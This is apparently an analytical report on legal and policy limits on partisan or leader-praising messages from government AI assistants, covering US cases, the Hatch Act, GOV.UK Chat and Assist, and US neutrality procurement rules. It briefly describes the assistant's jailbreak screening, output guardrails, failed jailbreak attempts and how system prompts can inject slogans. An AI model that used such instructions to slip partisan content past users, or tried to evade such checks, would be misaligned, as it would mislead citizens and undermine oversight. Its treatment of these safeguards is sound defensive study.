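The emails were part of what Cooper called a "multifront campaign to assign blame for the government shutdown". The Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote on its website, "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government." The State Department said it would limit website updates "due to the Democrat-led shutdown". The Department of Agriculture blamed a "Radical Left Democrat shutdown" and added a leader-centred message: "President Trump has made it clear he wants to keep the government open". But the Department of Education's own website had a neutral notice, according to Courthouse News' *Education Department must stop email responses blaming shutdown on 'Democrat Senators'* (2025).

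The union's lawsuit didn't ask Cooper to remove the banners, but he used them in a footnote to explain the limits of its claim. He imagined an IT worker whose agency tells them to put such a banner on its website. Even if the worker disagreed with every word, Cooper thought it "doubtful" that they could sue over compelled speech, because there is "little risk" that visitors would attribute the banner to whoever edited the site's code.

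The footnote follows directly from Cooper's main reasoning. The employees won because readers would connect the message with them, so this kind of claim fails where readers connect a message only with the agency. The footnote isn't binding, because the outcome didn't depend on it. Cooper also didn't decide whether the banners were lawful, since he considered only one kind of claim by one kind of employee.

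A public-facing assistant is much more like the banner than the email. When America.gov answers a question, the user sees the government's name and doesn't know who wrote the system prompt or maintains the search index. Those people would have the same problem as Cooper's IT worker. The assistant has no speech rights for an agency to violate. The user can't claim compelled speech either, because reading an answer doesn't force anyone to say anything. The First Amendment also generally leaves the US government free to choose its point of view when it speaks for itself. Cooper accepted this, writing that political officials are "free to blame whomever they wish for the shutdown".

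Suppose the department had closed its staff mailboxes in October 2025 and directed the public to a chatbot. A student asks why nobody has processed her loan form, and the chatbot replies that Democrat senators are blocking the funding. She reads the same accusation that the staff emails made, but it no longer appears under an employee's name, so the claim that succeeded before Cooper is unavailable. The ruling protects civil servants from having to speak for a party. The public benefited only because the department sent its message through those employees, which an agency that automates its replies doesn't need to do.

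A staff-facing assistant might answer email from an official's account while the official is on leave, and sign with the official's name. A partisan sentence in those replies would recreate the facts of the case almost exactly. The claim is weaker if the assistant only drafts the letter, because the official can delete the sentence before sending it. An order not to edit the draft, like the supervisor's "as-is", would strengthen the claim again. By contrast, a programme slogan in a draft press release is probably part of a press officer's official duties, because the job includes promoting the government's programmes.

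### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts the political activity of federal employees, defined as activity aimed at the "success or failure" of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for a partisan office. Garcia (2025), the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, quoted this definition when he asked for an investigation of the shutdown messages. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, investigates complaints and can ask a separate board to discipline the employee.

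One recent U.S. Office of Special Counsel case resembles a conversation with an assistant. *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes a federal employee who gave a patient a mental health test on Election Day. During the test, which took nearly three hours, he repeatedly expressed support for a presidential candidate, questioned the patient's opposing views and said he hoped she would reconsider. The case ended in a settlement.

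If an assistant had conducted that interview and made the same remarks, the patient would have felt similar pressure. But the Act applies to people, so the Office of Special Counsel would have to find an employee who had caused the remarks. An official who wrote "encourage users to vote for President Vale" into the system prompt would be an obvious candidate for discipline. The Act generally doesn't cover contractors, so it probably wouldn't apply to one who wrote the same instruction, and the president is exempt. If the assistant had picked up the remark from an old speech, there might be nobody to hold responsible, as under the Mexican ruling.

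The definition is also narrow, and lawyers disagreed about whether the shutdown messages met it, according to Nextgov's *Does agency messaging blaming Democrats for government shutdown violate the Hatch Act?* (2025). OPB's *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (2025) includes two assessments. Donald Sherman of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a group that often files complaints under the Act, thought a shutdown message might comply with the letter of the law because it didn't support a candidate or mention an election, but he had no doubt that it broke the spirit. The other assessment was that merely mentioning Democrats was probably lawful, but that explicitly blaming them and using the words "radical left" might not be. The housing secretary said he was "not worried at all" about the Act and that his department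 was only telling people what was going on, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*.

Praising a leader is even harder to fit into the definition than blaming a party, especially once the leader can't run again. CREW's *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* describes how the Office of Special Counsel went back to letting employees display campaign items at work as long as the items don't relate to a current candidate. If employees may wear a cap with a former candidate's name on duty, the phrase "Thanks to President Vale" is probably acceptable too during Vale's final term.

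Enforcement was slow even where the law might have applied. When the complaints about the banners arrived, the office's Hatch Act unit was on furlough and the disciplinary board had closed, Cronkite News (2025) reported. Almost a year later, the watchdog declined to discipline the agencies over the banners and email replies but warned them against "derogatory" messaging, according to *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (Newhouse, 2026). That report appeared on 25 September 2026, four days before America.gov opened. An assistant can repeat a partisan sentence in a great many conversations in a year, so a remedy this slow does little for the people who read it.

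### The ban on "publicity or propaganda"

Annual US spending laws also limit partisan messages by forbidding agencies to use public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress hasn't authorised. This ban suits an AI assistant better than the Hatch Act does, because it applies to the agency's spending and doesn't require finding an employee guilty.

Congress never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has worked out its meaning case by case and treats messages as unlawful if they are self-aggrandising, purely partisan or covert. An agency that breaks the ban has spent money Congress didn't give it, which also violates the Antideficiency Act. The amount doesn't matter. Protect Democracy (2026), a campaign group, cites GAO advice from 2017, given under similar restrictions, that a single dollar counts, and so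 does a like or retweet on social media. So an agency couldn't defend a partisan line in a system prompt by saying it cost almost nothing. The judges in Kerala, by contrast, treated the upkeep of the vaccination portal as too little public spending to make Modi's picture an advertisement.

GAO explained self-aggrandisement in 1952, when the National Labor Relations Board asked whether its information office's work was legal. GAO decided that it was. The ban was meant for publicity that plays up an agency's importance, and agencies could still give the public, or anyone who asked, the information they needed. A public-facing assistant does the same when it answers users' questions. A pension office's assistant might break the ban if it told every user how hard the office had worked for them. Messages thanking President Vale are a harder case, because the office would be promoting somebody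 else, and Vale's lawyers could argue that this isn't self-aggrandisement.

The test for purely partisan material is very demanding. Common Cause (2025), an American group unconnected with the Indian one, quotes it in a complaint about the shutdown banners. The material must be "completely devoid of any connection with official functions" and completely political. GAO found a violation in 2005, after the Department of Education had paid a public relations firm to analyse news coverage of its education reforms. The analysis scored stories partly on whether they presented the Republican Party as committed to education, and GAO saw no official use for that information. But a year earlier GAO had cleared a government flyer and advertisements about changes to Medicare, the health programme for older people, despite finding important omissions in them.

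The 2005 decision concerned research that the public never saw, but messages to the public usually have some link to an agency's work. The State Department's banner told visitors that it would limit updates, which they needed to know. An assistant's answer about a late passport could be defended in the same way, even if it blamed the delay on a "Democrat-led shutdown". Common Cause argues that the banners served party purposes because they assigned blame instead of giving neutral information. That seems right about the offending words, but GAO's test makes it easy for an agency to defend a partisan clause by pairing it with a useful one. It would make more sense to judge the partisan clause in an assistant's answer separately. The passport office can explain the delay without naming a party, as the Department of Education's original template showed.

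Covert propaganda is government material that hides its source. In 2004 GAO ruled against the Department of Health and Human Services over video segments about the Medicare changes. The segments looked like news reports, with a hired narrator who signed off as a reporter, and some television stations broadcast them without telling viewers that the government had made them. An assistant that appears on an official website under the agency's name doesn't hide its source. The rule against covert propaganda would matter if officials used a staff-facing assistant to write posts or articles and published them under the names of supposedly independent people. A clear label on the chat window tells users the source, but it doesn't keep the answers from blaming or praising a party.

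GAO can publish a finding that an agency broke the law, but it can't fine the agency or order it to stop. Common Cause (2025) asked GAO in October 2025 to investigate the Department of Education's emails. In March 2026, House Democrats asked it to review an airport video that attributed long queues to "the ongoing Democrat shutdown" of the agency that runs security checks. Both requests came from outsiders who had seen the messages. An assistant gives each answer to one person, so outsiders would find it much harder to collect the evidence.

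### A court blocks advertisements praising the president

The Trump administration had set aside $20 million of public money for advertisements celebrating the president, according to Common Dreams' *Siding With DNC a Week Before Midterms* (2026). In October 2026, pro-democracy groups won a first court order against the advertisements (Hutzler, *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads halted by federal judge*, 12 October 2026). A New York judge's order barred officials from airing them or spending more on them until 15 November, after the midterm elections.

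The Democratic National Committee, the opposition party's national organisation, brought its own case in Washington. The government called the advertisements public service announcements and said the campaign was over. Judge Loren AliKhan at first declined to add a second order, though she seemed to agree that the advertisements were propaganda, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Government-Funded Trump Ad Campaign*. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Using Taxpayer Funds for TV Ads* (2026) reports that she blocked them on 28 October. Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban* reports her finding that the committee was likely to show that the spending broke the propaganda ban.

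AliKhan's ruling is the best American support for a claim against an assistant that praises a president. It applied the ban to leader-centred messages, and a judge can enforce an order in a way that GAO cannot. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned a large television campaign just before an election. The plaintiff was a national party with an obvious interest in the result. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show harm before they will hear a case, so a pensioner who reads one sentence of thanks to Vale would have to persuade a court that the sentence harmed them. That would be difficult if the rest of the answer was correct and the pension arrived on time.

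These are the main federal limits on a partisan assistant, apart from a separate rule on the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy. They would probably stop an official from using an assistant to campaign for a candidate, but they are much less likely to stop an assistant that gives accurate help all year and adds a few words of credit to the president each time.

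## GOV.UK Chat and the British rules on civil service impartiality

British civil servants must support the policies of whichever party is in office without promoting the party. GOV.UK Chat, the assistant in the government's mobile app, probably repeats few slogans because it draws on a type of official page that rarely contains them. Government press officers have a different assistant, Assist, which helps them write the pages where slogans are common.

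### What officials may promote

Under *Part 1 The civil service* of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the civil service's code must require officials to assist the administration of the day "whatever its political complexion". *The Civil Service code* defines impartiality partly as "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions". Officials must keep the confidence of current ministers while acting in a way that would let them work just as well for those ministers' opponents. They must not use official resources, which include an assistant's servers and staff, for party purposes.

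An official told to put a party slogan into a system prompt can object to a manager and, if that fails, to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates the service. The American employees in the automatic email case won because readers might think the words were theirs. A British official doesn't need to show that, so the code would also help someone like Judge Cooper's hypothetical IT worker who puts up a partisan banner. But an official whose complaint fails and who still can't accept the instruction has to resign. Citizens who read the slogan can't complain under the code.

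The Government Communication Service, the professional body for the government's press and campaign staff, applies the code to publicity in its *Propriety and ethics guidance for government communicators*. Under this guidance, publicity must be objective, explanatory and relevant to the government's responsibilities. It must not be party political or easy to misrepresent as such. Officials must also run it economically and be able to justify the cost to the public.

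These rules still allow officials to argue for government policy. Press officers should "make as positive a case as the facts warrant", even for a policy the opposition detests. They must not present the policy as belonging to a party, defend it in party terms or directly attack the opposition's views. A campaign may win the governing party some credit, as long as that isn't "the primary or a significant purpose".

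The rules also allow officials to acknowledge a minister's part in a policy, but officials must avoid "personal image-making", which is the job of the minister's party. An assistant could therefore say "The pensions minister announced the change on Monday". If it thanked the minister in every answer about pensions, it would be building the minister's image, even if each answer was correct.

The guidance has no general ban on programme slogans. It rules out "political slogans" only in its advice on ministers who repost official material on their own accounts. Officials could therefore use "levelling up" in press releases while it was government policy, although the phrase had also appeared in the Conservative manifesto. The limits are tighter on television and radio, where a government information campaign can't list the government's achievements. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, allowed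 government advertisements that list achievements.

Under the guidance, publicity on politically controversial matters should also generally not reach people who didn't ask for it, unless it clearly and directly affects their interests. This rule was written for leaflets and mailings, but it fits assistants well. Someone who asks an assistant how to claim a pension has asked for the steps and the form, not for a sentence about the government's record on pensions.

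Unlike the American Hatch Act, the guidance also bars departments from hiring a public relations firm for work that would be improper for a civil servant, such as building a minister's image. The same principle should cover a software contractor who writes a system prompt.

### Extra limits before elections

On 7 May 2026, Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments and many English areas elected councils. In *May 2026 Elections* (2026), the Cabinet Office asked civil servants to take special care from 26 March for Scotland, 8 April for Wales and 16 April for the English contests. Routine business could continue because the national government was staying in office, but officials had to be careful with announcements that touched on campaign issues, with paid publicity, and with official websites, including GOV.UK. For general elections, the Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024*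 (2024) sets a stricter rule that departments should not be seen to "compete with the election campaign for public attention".

GOV.UK Chat became available to app users on 26 March 2026, the day the pre-election period of special care began for Scotland. The government didn't publicise it until 14 May, a week after polling day. The team that builds the assistant explained in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that the quiet start let it observe how people used the service in real conditions. The overlap with the election period may therefore be a coincidence. More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the publicity, six of which fell before the vote.

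An assistant that only answers questions hardly competes with a campaign for attention, but it would start to if it volunteered news of the government's successes. According to *Message Queue consumption*, a page for the assistant's developers, GOV.UK Chat updates its search index whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, and deletes a page's text when the editor withdraws it. An editor who removes a slogan from GOV.UK before an election therefore also removes it from the assistant's sources.

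### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the assistant first ran on the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The assistant's official transparency record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4. The team can switch to newer models as they appear. It doesn't fine-tune them, so any slant from training comes from Anthropic or the text it collected.

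The software first checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then checks whether the user is trying to "jailbreak" the assistant, or trick it into producing something it shouldn't. Next, the model sorts the question by type, because a greeting, a request for advice and a question about passports each need a different response.

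For a question it can answer, the software searches GOV.UK. It has already split about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step that re-ranks the results by giving more weight to some types of document, so that current and relevant pages come first.

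Claude then writes an answer from the best passages. Its instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance, to follow GOV.UK's style and to ignore what it learned in training. A second call to a language model checks the draft, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. The answer includes links to its source pages.

In the first of the two public pilots, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Users tried to jailbreak it 508 times during the pilots and never succeeded. By the week of the official launch, the app had 563,000 registered users, all of whom could turn the assistant on.

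### Why guidance contains few slogans

Official descriptions of GOV.UK Chat show how much the choice of sources matters. At the launch, technology secretary Liz Kendall said, "For too long, navigating government has felt like a full-time job." The opening words encourage readers to blame earlier governments and credit this one. The guidance page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describes the same product without assigning blame or credit. It says that the assistant should make answers easier to find, that it can make mistakes and that users should check the links. An assistant that searched ministers' statements could repeat Kendall's line to someone who only wanted to know what the tool does.

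GOV.UK's editorial rules keep such lines out of guidance. *Planning content*, which newer guidance is replacing, says a page about how to apply for a scheme can include one or two sentences on what the scheme is. Editors should leave out why the scheme exists, how much government money it has received, who runs it and any "aspirational statements about the intended outcome". Guidance for specialists must not promote government policies. The current advice in *Use the right tone* is to keep the tone "emotionless" because adjectives can sound "like spin". Under these rules, an editor would cut "Thanks to President Vale" from a page about claiming a pension.

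The editors adopted these rules mainly because people who want to complete a task don't read background text. About 80% of visits to GOV.UK are to guidance. The assistant's protection against slogans is largely a by-product of this older effort to make web pages useful. The same software would give much less protection in a country whose government benefit pages open with praise of the president.

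Editors publish promotional text elsewhere on the site. According to *Choose a content type*, press releases are published as news articles and ministers' speeches under a separate "speech" type, so software can easily leave them out. GOV.UK's search index holds 13,577 speeches and 51,033 news stories, according to the site's *Document type* pages for each. The assistant's developers set the types it may use in a configuration file, and *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* gives a short command that prints the list. A reviewer with access could check the list in a minute, which is much easier than reading thousands of answers.

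The 2024 pilot reportedly left out ministers' speeches and press releases, and the government's current descriptions imply that the assistant still leaves them out. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the assistant's answers come exclusively from published guidance, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Including speeches would bring in more programme slogans than party ones, because officials must remove party political messages from a speech before publishing it on GOV.UK. Officials may miss some of these messages, and they could leave in a phrase like "levelling up" because it was also government policy.

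Source selection can't remove a slogan from an official title such as the Levelling Up Fund. The team's blog calls GOV.UK Chat one of the "Prime Minister's AI Exemplars", a programme title that credits a leader, as the fictional President Vale Pension Guarantee does. If that title appeared in guidance, the assistant could repeat it and still be following its instructions.

### Questions the assistant can't answer

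Restricting the sources to guidance also makes the assistant refuse reasonable questions. In the 2024 pilot, it reportedly declined to answer a question about the "corporation tax regime" and another about the Grenfell inquiry, the public investigation of a 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block.

These two refusals probably have different explanations. GOV.UK has plenty of guidance on corporation tax, so the assistant should have been able to answer that question. In the web pilot, the team noticed that people sometimes phrased questions in a way the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and they later enabled it to ask what the user meant. "Corporation tax regime" seems to be that kind of phrasing, because it could mean the rates, the rules or the whole system. A follow-up question wouldn't have helped with Grenfell. An inquiry's findings aren't guidance for completing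 a task, so a better model with the same sources should still decline to answer.

The same limit affects slogans. A citizen may reasonably ask what "levelling up" meant or what the government promised under that name. The answer is in policy papers and speeches, so GOV.UK Chat will probably not give it. The limit stops the assistant from using the slogan in its own voice, but also from reporting what it meant. This seems acceptable for a service that helps people with tax, driving and benefits, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to explain what the government is doing.

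Refusing by type of document is more transparent and even-handed than refusing by topic. When America.gov stopped answering a question about the 2020 election, nobody outside could tell why. GOV.UK Chat's limit on document types was public before the launch and applies equally to facts that help the government and facts that embarrass it. Ministers could still have the list changed, but the change would be visible and would affect a whole class of pages.

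### Six criteria, none of them impartiality

The team judges each new version of the assistant by six criteria:

- groundedness, or whether the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK text that the search found
- relevance and answer rate
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability, or whether performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety, or reducing the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

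None of these measures impartiality. Reputational safety comes closest, since an answer that praised the governing party would embarrass the government, but rude or wrong answers would embarrass it too. Groundedness can work against impartiality, because an answer that repeated a guidance page's thanks to a minister would be fully grounded. The transparency record discusses only two risks, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers, which don't cover a slogan copied from an official page.

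The accuracy score may reflect some slogans, because assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and a strict assessor could apply the rule about tone to a slogan. But the 90% figure combines every kind of fault, so it can't show how often answers contained slogans or whether they favoured one party's policies over another's. Measuring political slant would need a separate test.

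*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page for developers updated in April 2026, lists "political rhetoric" among the things the final check on answers should exclude, along with personal data and advice on anything illegal. The model that runs the check receives a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that the answer breaks. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team decided to add the check in July 2024, after testers trying to make the assistant fail found problems that better prompts seemed unable to fix.

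How well the check works on slogans depends on what counts as "political rhetoric". An attack on the opposition surely counts, but "Thanks to the minister, you can now apply online" might not, because it is polite and mostly about the application. The team keeps the wording of its prompts private because, according to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, jailbreak tests had shown how much the prompts would help an attacker. That is a good reason, but the team could still publish its definition of political rhetoric with a few examples.

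The check can also be too strict. *Output guardrails* warned that false alarms would limit what the assistant could do. Blocking an answer removes the useful information along with the slogan, so a pensioner could lose instructions for making a claim because the source page contains one sentence of praise. Removing that sentence from the page would be better for all its readers.

### Assist and the press office

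Assist is for the government communicators who write the press releases that GOV.UK Chat leaves out. Its uses include drafting communications plans, suggesting campaign ideas and checking work against government standards, according to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*. About 6,500 communicators had access in October 2025, when the tool ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users report saving around three hours a week, according to the Cabinet Office's transparency record.

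Press officers need programme slogans to present the minister's policies, so a filter for them would make Assist worse. Assist should observe the boundary between the government and the party. For example, civil servants may check the facts about their department in a minister's speech to a party conference, but they must not draft the speech. An assistant that followed the propriety guidance would also check those facts and decline to draft the speech.

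Assist has probably not been given these rules. The record lists seven documents that it can search when a user turns that feature on. Most cover communication practice, including accessibility, sign language, behaviour change and campaign evaluation. The seventh is the *Plan for Change*, which Keir Starmer's government published in December 2024. Its title is a programme slogan that echoes "Change", the title of Labour's manifesto that year. The list doesn't include the propriety guidance, which is the main guidance on how officials may use such a slogan.

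Assist could get the rules from another source. It has a system prompt written for government communications, which the record doesn't quote, and Claude may have been trained on the propriety guidance, which is public. But the Cabinet Office claims that Assist "ensures that outputs automatically adhere" to the profession's best practice and standards, which is hard to accept for propriety when the relevant document is missing from the library. Assessors passed the tool on all 14 points of the government's standard for digital services in April 2025, but their report, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025), doesn't discuss propriety or impartiality.

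Assist can also search GOV.UK. Unless its developers have restricted that search, it can find the speeches and news stories that GOV.UK Chat avoids. This access makes sense for a press officer who needs the minister's own words, but a draft can then pick up promotional language from many sources.

The Cabinet Office relies on users to catch problems. The Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) warns that Assist "cannot replace human judgement on accuracy and appropriateness", and all users must take a course on AI before using it. A separate course on propriety is compulsory only for communicators in ministerial departments, and "strongly recommended" for those in arm's length bodies, which are public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers. According to the Government Communication Service's *Introducing Assist*, the tool is in more than 175 government organisations,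 so some users may be judging the propriety of its drafts without having taken the propriety course.

Ministers and their advisers sometimes ask for graphics or briefings about particular parliamentary constituencies. The propriety guidance requires a factual reason for choosing those places, and the department's most senior official makes the final decision. Writing the material used to take long enough that somebody would probably ask why it was necessary. With Assist, a press officer could draft a version for each of the 650 constituencies in an afternoon, or only for the 40 that the governing party is most afraid of losing. Choosing only those 40 would be biased even if every draft were accurate and free of party slogans.

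## The US rule that language models bought by government be politically neutral

US federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two standards, truthfulness and political neutrality. President Trump set these standards in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025. The laws and codes in the earlier cases apply to assistants mostly by analogy, but this order covers language models directly. It restricts vendors much more than the agencies that use their models, so it does little about slogans that an agency adds after the purchase.

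### Two principles and a list of documents

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf. Its director, Vought (2025), gave agencies their instructions on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as memorandum M-26-04.

The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. America.gov met this standard when it corrected Trump's claim about inflation. Its later refusal to discuss the 2020 election is harder to judge, because the principle covers whether answers are true and doesn't mention refusals.

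The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to that user. A model can therefore write a partisan speech if a user asks for it.

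The memo covers any language model an agency buys, however it is used. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts models agencies get under a free open-source licence, though agencies should check these models before using them.

Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
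- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- guides that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that break the principles

An agency can ask the vendor for more information if the planned use calls for it, as the memo notes may be the case for public-facing models. This can include the vendor's system prompts, the content its filters block and the results of its bias tests.

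By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo requires this channel only for "agency users", so a member of the public who reads a partisan answer may have to complain to the vendor instead. Contracts should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a fault. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

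The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff with the same title as the memo, shows how one agency carried this out. From 8 May 2026, new contracts for language models had to include the department's own neutrality clause, which also binds subcontractors. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The department left out its management and operating contracts for now, a large gap because contractors run most of its national laboratories under them.

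### Changes made for other governments

An agency can also request a list of changes the company made to its model to follow the rules of any government other than the federal one, including US states and foreign countries. For example, the agency could find out whether the company had adjusted its model to satisfy Chinese rules on political content or a Colorado law.

The memo lists no matching item for changes made at the request of US officials. If a White House adviser asked a company to make its model describe the president's record more favorably, an agency might notice the result in the vendor's system prompt or bias tests, but no item on the list covers who requested the change.

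The budget office may have thought the question unnecessary because the government already knows what its own officials have asked for. But the agency buying the model may not know about a call from the White House. Even if it found out, it answers to the same president, and the memo doesn't require it to tell the public.

### A slogan in an agency's system prompt

The memo suggests asking vendors about useful features such as "customizable system instructions", which an agency can add to the vendor's own. An official could use these to make an assistant open every answer with Trump's line about America.gov, "The federal government no longer stands in your way".

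Whether that would break the rule depends partly on who wrote the instruction, because the ban on encoding judgments applies to "developers". The memo doesn't define this word, but it mostly uses "LLM developer" for the company that made the model, not resellers or other intermediaries. An official who edits a system prompt would hardly count as a developer. A contractor who builds the assistant might, but the agency would then be accusing the contractor of a violation that the agency itself had ordered.

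The slogan would also have to be a partisan or ideological judgment. Trump's line implies that earlier governments stood in people's way, but the agency could call it a description of better service. "Thanks to President Vale" is even harder to fit the definition, because it doesn't mention a party or support a doctrine. An instruction to blame late passports on a "Democrat-led shutdown" would clearly qualify.

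A citizen who asks how to renew a passport hasn't prompted any of these phrases. But the exception also covers judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user, which probably means the user can easily find out about them. If so, an agency could comply by publishing its system prompt, even if the prompt included an instruction to blame Democrats. Publication would help journalists and researchers, but few citizens would read the prompt before using the assistant.

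The exception works better for assistants that government staff use. A press officer who asks for a draft containing the programme slogan has prompted the slogan and should get it. But an official who wanted a plain letter about a disability claim has not prompted the slogan if the system prompt adds it to every draft.

The principle's ban applies only to developers, but its opening sentence requires the model to be neutral without saying who must keep it neutral. An assistant that blames Democrats in its answers about passports fails that requirement, whoever wrote the instruction. So the accusation probably breaches the rule, at least if the agency hides the instruction, while the programme slogan and the thanks to Vale probably don't.

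Even a clear breach might have no consequences. Agencies enforce the memo through the vendor's contract, and the vendor did nothing wrong if the agency wrote the partisan line. An official could report the answer, but the report would go to the same agency. The Education Department's employees could at least sue over the words sent under their names.

The Department of Energy's letter goes a little further by barring the department from deploying an AI system without documented compliance. A careful official might therefore check the system prompt before launch. But the letter is guidance for the department's own staff, so a citizen would find it difficult to enforce.

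### The contract clause from March to October 2026

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, wrote a standard clause for AI contracts, number 552.239-7001. The clause's neutrality terms changed a great deal between versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required of the contractor | "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | must "ensure" compliance | "reasonable efforts" |
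| Truthful, objective answers | required | required | required |
| Neutrality, with a ban on partisan judgments | required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | required, with no dogma named | removed |
| Government's own tests for bias | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Cost of shutting the system down after a breach | contractor liable, with no cap | contractor liable up to a cap, after a warning | contractor liable for up to 25% of the affected order |

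The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can easily find. It also would have barred an AI system from refusing to produce an output because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". An agency could have argued that this clause overrode a company policy against its model writing praise of a leader.

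The March draft would also have made hidden instructions harder to expose. It gave the government ownership of any system prompt submitted on its behalf and required contractors to keep confidential any configuration they did specially for an agency. The agency could still have published the prompt, but a contractor who disliked a slogan in it would have needed permission to do so.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June that dropped the ban on refusals but tightened the neutrality terms (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft listed ways ideological content could enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts. Slogans reach an assistant's answers by the same four routes.

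That list would have covered a contractor who wrote a partisan line into a system prompt. The draft had a separate category for companies that adapt a model through system prompts and retrieval sources, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause would not have covered an agency that wrote the line itself, because it bound only contractors and their suppliers.

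CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected to the June draft, arguing that companies that configure or use somebody else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. This objection is fair when the slant comes from training, which such a company can't see or change, but much weaker when it comes from a system prompt the company wrote.

GSA announced the final version on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets it change its purchasing rules before the formal rulemaking. The final version drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users want facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause covers chatbots and AI document tools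 that agencies buy, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it should apply to most government assistants bought through GSA.

Parts of the neutrality rule remain elsewhere in the clause. Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. They must report within seven days any significant change that makes a model's outputs more biased. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time.

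The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" describes a slogan in an answer about pensions fairly well, because the pensioner didn't ask for it. But only the government can run these tests, and it is unlikely to use them to look for its own slogans.

The executive order and the memo still apply to agencies, even though GSA's clause no longer includes the neutrality terms. The memo requires new contracts to address both truth-seeking and neutrality, but the clause now mostly covers truth-seeking. An agency that uses the clause may therefore need to add its own neutrality terms, as the Department of Energy did.

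### Who decides what counts as neutral

The administration argues that officials and citizens need reliable answers, and that a model with a built-in political agenda may distort facts. The order says one AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a model that does this. The Department of Energy's letter adds that neutral systems help maintain public trust.

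Four civil liberties and technology groups asked GSA in August 2026 to remove the neutrality terms: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn. They argued that the June draft used words like "objectivity" without saying how developers should put them into practice or measure them. The government would then use its own tests to decide whether a model complied, so a company that wanted to keep its contract might change its model to suit the administration's politics.

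This concern applies especially to messages that promote leaders. Suppose a model is asked about President Vale's pension reform and answers that the reform helped most pensioners but left some worse off. Vale's officials could call the second half of that answer ideological, and the company that sells the model might find it easier to remove than to defend. The model's answers would then become more flattering to Vale, even though nobody had ordered that.

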